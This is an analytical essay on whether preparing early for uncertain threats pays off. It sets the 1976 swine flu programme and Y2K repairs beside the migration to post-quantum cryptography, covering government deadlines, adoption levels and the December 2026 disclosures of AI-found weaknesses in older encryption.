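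In February 1976, a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In March, President Gerald Ford asked for enough vaccine for every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people between October and mid-December, but the virus never spread beyond the base. Officials then stopped the program because some of those people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all, and about 30 vaccinated patients with the syndrome died. The government later paid about $90 million in compensation.

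Countries that vaccinated no one against swine flu had no epidemic either, so nobody credits the vaccine with preventing one. But a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary can still have been a reasonable bet. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review written for the US health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, and that nobody had asked for those estimates at the time. The 1957 flu pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans. A 2% chance of a repeat means 2,000 deaths on average, so a program that could prevent a tenth of them would save 200 lives on average and cause about 30 deaths.

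That calculation compares vaccinating with doing nothing. Officials could also have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread, as some scientists advised. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized them for deciding on manufacture and injection at the same time, since evidence about the virus would arrive during the months of manufacture. Officials reasonably feared that flu would cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, since the clinics needed ten weeks to reach 45 million. But by October, eight months had passed without another outbreak, which was a good reason to keep the vaccine in storage.

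In both cases the best evidence comes from people who hadn't prepared. An institution can create some of that evidence itself. A company in 1999 could keep a copy of its unrepaired software, run it on a test machine with the clock set forward, and count the failures that its spending had prevented.

### The bill and the deadlines for new encryption

In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. The estimate excludes national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. It averages about $650 million a year, under 1% of what civilian agencies spend on information technology. The federal government spent more than twice the $7.1 billion total, about $16 billion in 2024 dollars, preparing its computers for the year 2000.

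The $7.1 billion estimate is probably too low now because the schedule has changed. Since 2022, the government's goal had been to finish by 2035. An executive order of June 2026 shortened the deadline for "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems", according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). These must use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order also notes that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data to read later, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), so the harvesting argument is now part of the official case for the dates.

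A shorter schedule costs more if agencies have to discard equipment early. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, tells them to build the new encryption into hardware replacements they have already planned, to keep costs down. Suppose an agency's network equipment lasts eight years and its machines are evenly spread in age. Starting in June 2026, ordinary replacement would reach all of it by the end of 2035, but only about 56% by the end of 2030. With a 2030 deadline, the agency would have to replace or upgrade the rest early. The eight-year lifetime is invented, but any agency can substitute its own figure.

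Otto's description of the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 is true only of key exchange in the priority systems. Vought's memo allows until 2031 for those systems' signatures and until 2035 for the remaining systems. The memo doesn't cover national security systems. For those, Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post-quantum cryptography* lists a rule that all new purchases must resist quantum attack from 2027, and a 2035 deadline for all systems.

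| Government | Plans due | Priority systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, civilian agencies | October 2026 | 2030 for key exchange, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| US, national security systems | — | New purchases from January 2027 | 2035 |
| UK | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU | National plans under way by the end of 2026 | 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| Australia | 2026 | Work started by 2028 | 2030 |

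The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the British dates in March 2025 and has not changed them. EU member states agreed on the EU dates in a June 2025 roadmap. Australia's signals agency has the strictest schedule. It wants organizations to stop using the old public-key methods altogether by the end of 2030.

The main US civilian schedule has been moved earlier once. Companies have moved their dates more readily. Google chose 2029, and Cloudflare moved its date from 2029 to 2027. A company that runs its own software can change its date with one decision, whereas a government's date binds thousands of organizations that depend on suppliers with their own schedules.

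### How far the move has got

Web browsing is well ahead of everything else in adopting post-quantum key exchange. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported that about 2% of the connections reaching it used the method in early 2024. By October 2025, more than half of the traffic from human visitors did. Google had turned it on by default in Chrome in spring 2024, and Apple did the same on its phones in autumn 2025. Hundreds of millions of people got the protection by installing an update, most without knowing it.

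That figure covers only the connection between a visitor's browser and Cloudflare's network. The connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use the old encryption, and so may the links between a bank's branches, databases and backup site.

Institutions that have to do the work themselves are much further behind. Muncaster (2026), in *Europol and US GAO Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's spending watchdog, checked 24 federal agencies for a prioritized inventory of vulnerable cryptography, an estimate of the money needed, and tests of the replacements. None had fully done all three. The GAO blamed a shortage of expertise and a lack of procedures and test plans, and made 89 recommendations to 23 of the agencies.

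The GAO published this report on October 6, 2026, but it had sent the original to the agencies in September 2025, so its findings predate the June order. Under Vought's memo, agencies had until about October 22 to submit migration plans, and some will have done much of the missing work to prepare them. The findings still cast further doubt on the $7.1 billion figure, because an agency can't estimate the cost of replacing vulnerable systems it hasn't listed.

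Swiss banks and insurers seem to be in a similar position. Their regulator, FINMA, cited a survey that found missing action plans and a lack of concrete strategies, according to *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The American and Swiss findings are both mostly about lists and plans, not hard engineering.

### Why key exchange went first

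Key exchange is the more urgent half because it protects secrets that an eavesdropper can record today and decrypt later. It is also much easier to change. When a browser contacts a website, the two sides compare the methods they support and pick one they share. Google could therefore add the new method to Chrome before any website supported it, and websites could add it before other browsers did. If one side hadn't upgraded, the connection still worked using the old method.

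A signature is useful only if whoever checks it accepts the method. Before a website can drop its old certificate, the companies that issue certificates have to offer a new kind, browsers have to trust it, and the site's owner has to decide what to do about old phones and card terminals that can't read it. Government login cards raise the same problem. According to Vought's memo, one federal office is still testing door and computer access systems with the new methods.

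Post-quantum cryptography also increases the amount of data sent. In an elliptic-curve exchange, each side sends 32 bytes. With ML-KEM, in the version most browsers use, one side sends 1,184 bytes and the other replies with 1,088, which adds a little over two kilobytes to a connection. Post-quantum signatures add far more, because one visit to a website typically involves five of them. The server signs to prove that it holds the site's key, one authority vouches for that key, a second vouches for the first authority, and two public logs confirm that they have recorded the certificate. The visitor also receives two public keys.

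In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312, so five signatures and two public keys take about 14.7 kilobytes. The elliptic-curve equivalent is under half a kilobyte. Vought's memo gives ML-DSA signatures as 1 to 2 kilobytes and warns that even this can strain bandwidth in some uses. SLH-DSA, the backup method, has larger signatures still and is slower to sign with.

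This order of work was sensible for a quantum threat that was probably a decade away, but it suits an attack by ordinary computers less well. If somebody could forge elliptic-curve signatures in 2028, the harm would begin at once, and few institutions have started to replace those signatures.

### The first week of December 2026

Two sets of findings, one about the replacement encryption and one about the encryption now in use, became public within days of each other and support different conclusions.

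The first was Anthropic's research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said it had no practical attack, but Otto quotes it as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. On Tuesday, December 1, Katharine Braddick, who heads the regulator for British banks and insurers, told a parliamentary committee that recent cryptographic research was a concern. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reports that firms were urged to make contingency plans in case their encryption proved weak. According to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026), the NCSC judged the same day that an attack would need too much computing power to threaten the standards, and that organizations should keep to their existing timelines.

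The second set came out on Wednesday, December 2, when the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to the notice, as quoted by Tsai, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which it doesn't name. Otto lists what the NSA asked for: an inventory of public-key algorithms, newer systems for managing keys and certificates, a decision about each piece of equipment that can't be updated, and a move to the current protocol for secure web connections. The advisory came 30 days before the rule on new purchases took effect.

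The NSA and two other federal bodies said the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Anthropic published. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian agencies also urged faster adoption. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda's reading was narrower, and he thought RSA might serve as a stopgap. Prince knew more than Valsorda, but he was offering a safe rule to follow and couldn't explain the evidence for it.

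Britain's response was calmer, although its officials confirmed the discovery. The NCSC called for urgent action "in line with NCSC timelines", the dates it had already set, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, said most users needed a measured approach. The Bank of England reportedly went a little further, pressing lenders to move as quickly as possible at the first meeting of its new Systemic Resilience Council, also on Wednesday. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) bases this on a Reuters account from two people who knew of the discussions. The Bank has published no new deadline, though its financial policy committee had already said that the most important institutions should finish ahead of the national timetable.

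On Thursday, December 3, Martin Moloney, a senior official at the Financial Stability Board, told a banking conference that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". He gave two reasons. Governments treat cyber risk as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do. Bank regulators' usual tool, making banks hold more capital, helps banks absorb losses but doesn't necessarily protect them from a cyberattack, which can expose customers' records.

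Anthropic and OpenAI spoke last, on December 5, although they had found the weaknesses and reported them to the government earlier. They said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They also moved their migration up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Ma (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the flaws probably affect the same older systems that post-quantum cryptography was meant to replace.

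The American and British advice differs less than it first appears, because the NSA was addressing networks with some of the longest-lived secrets in the country, while the NCSC was addressing everybody. Still, a British bank now has a 2035 completion date and an informal request to hurry, and the request is hard to rank against other work. The call for contingency plans is more useful because a bank can act on it this month. A good plan would name the person who would decide and the connections to close or reroute if a supplier suddenly announced that a key-exchange method no longer worked.

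Business Quarter notes that several banks often depend on one supplier, and those banks can then move only as fast as the supplier does. Regulators could probably achieve more by pressing a few suppliers than by writing to every bank.

### Was it luck?

Institutions adopted post-quantum cryptography because of a forecast about quantum computers, and it has turned out to protect them from a weakness that AI found without a quantum computer. An institution that migrated in 2024 because it expected a cryptographically relevant quantum computer by 2030 was right to migrate, but this doesn't make its forecast any more accurate, and the forecast remains unsettled.

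Early preparation succeeded partly because of lucky timing. NIST finished its standards in August 2024, a little over two years before the NSA's notice. If the same discoveries had come in the summer of 2022, there would have been no finished standard to switch to, and researchers were about to break SIKE, one of the candidates. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), called this the perfect time for a powerful new way of attacking cryptography to appear, because the world was already comparing replacements and switching to them. He added that this holds only if AI doesn't undermine all of the hard problems at once.

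It was also lucky that the older mathematics had the more urgent weakness, since replacements fail too. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* says that many post-quantum encryption algorithms have been broken, and that an attack on McEliece, a scheme that had held up for nearly 50 years, appeared in August 2026.

The rest was more deliberate. Because Shor's method exploits a pattern in RSA and elliptic curves, NIST had to look for replacements built on different mathematics. Such schemes have a fair chance of surviving an attack on the old kind, however that attack is found. In his 2015 note, Mosca had already allowed for "some other method". In his memo, written five months before the NSA's notice, Vought told agencies to make their algorithms easy to swap in case of any future weakness, not only because of quantum computers.

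How well the preparation carries over depends on which part an institution bought. The table shows what each part does against three causes.

| Preparation | Quantum computer | Ordinary attack on elliptic curves | Practical attack on lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the encryption in use | Shows what to replace | Shows what to replace | Shows what to replace |
| Algorithms that a software update can change | Speeds up the switch | Speeds up the switch | Speeds up the switch |
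| ML-KEM alone | Protects | Protects | Fails |
| Elliptic curve combined with ML-KEM | Protects | Protects | Protects, unless the attacker also has a quantum computer |
| SLH-DSA signatures | Protects | Protects | Protects |

The inventory and the changeable algorithms help against every cause, and the inventory is part of the work that the GAO found unfinished. The combined method does better than ML-KEM alone, but in his memo Vought calls it "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh the trade-offs first. That caution made sense in June, but since the lattice papers, the extra complexity seems justified for key exchange, where browsers already use the combined method at a very large scale.

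The older cases suggest the same distinction between defending against a cause and defending against an effect. The 1976 vaccine worked against one strain of flu and was useless once that strain disappeared. The British plan for pandemic flu was poorly suited to a coronavirus. Repairs to two-digit years fixed only that problem. But the preparations for 2000 also included emergency procedures and backup sites, which can be used whatever closes the main office. By several accounts, New York institutions relied on some of these preparations after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

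Before spending money, a committee can ask which parts of its plan would still work if the threat came from a source nobody had forecast. If most of the plan would still work, the committee has a good reason to start early even on a doubtful forecast, because the preparation will be useful if any one of several possible causes occurs.

This argument is easy to take too far. People can see almost any purchase they want as general-purpose, and one fortunate case doesn't show how often such spending turns out to be useful. Many precautions never get a second use, and those cases are rarely written about.

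### What it did for those who had waited

Institutions that had done nothing by December 2026 fared differently depending on where their encryption was. A small company whose website sat behind a large network such as Cloudflare already had post-quantum protection on much of its visitors' traffic, which put it in the same position as the Italian bank in 1999. The network did not provide this protection for the company's internal links or its suppliers' systems.

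An institution that waited can now buy products that follow finished standards, and it avoided paying for early versions that it might have had to replace. But it has less time left, and when every bank in a country asks the same few suppliers for the same upgrade in the same year, prices rise and some customers have to wait. Starting early would have cost little if it had meant only taking an inventory and asking each supplier about dates.

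Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which now intend to migrate in about six months, had planned to take several years. They have not published the cost of the faster schedule.

Migrating next year can't protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Visitors whose browsers switched to the combined method in 2024 have two more years of protected traffic than those who switch now. The method protects that traffic against an attack that hardly anyone had in mind in 2024.

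Waiting to protect low-value data was reasonable and may still be. The hospital group earns about $150,000 a year by delaying a $3 million upgrade to its booking system, against a quantum risk of at most $36,000. A year's recorded bookings are worth $9 million, so the group should now switch if it puts the chance of a practical attack by ordinary computers within the year above about 1.3%. Officials say there is no immediate threat, which suggests the chance is small, but a committee that knows neither the algorithm nor the method has no good way to tell whether it is below 1.3%. The decision to leave the bookings alone was easy before December but is now close, and the cheapest response is to ask the supplier when the upgrade will be part of a routine release.

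It may eventually be possible to find out who was right, more clearly than it was after the year 2000 preparations. A mathematical weakness remains after people stop using the encryption. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish their methods once most of the world has moved to new encryption, anyone will be able to test the attack on the retired systems and work out how much computing it would have taken to break them in 2027. If the attack turns out to need more computers than exist, the rush will have achieved little beyond an earlier defense against quantum computers.
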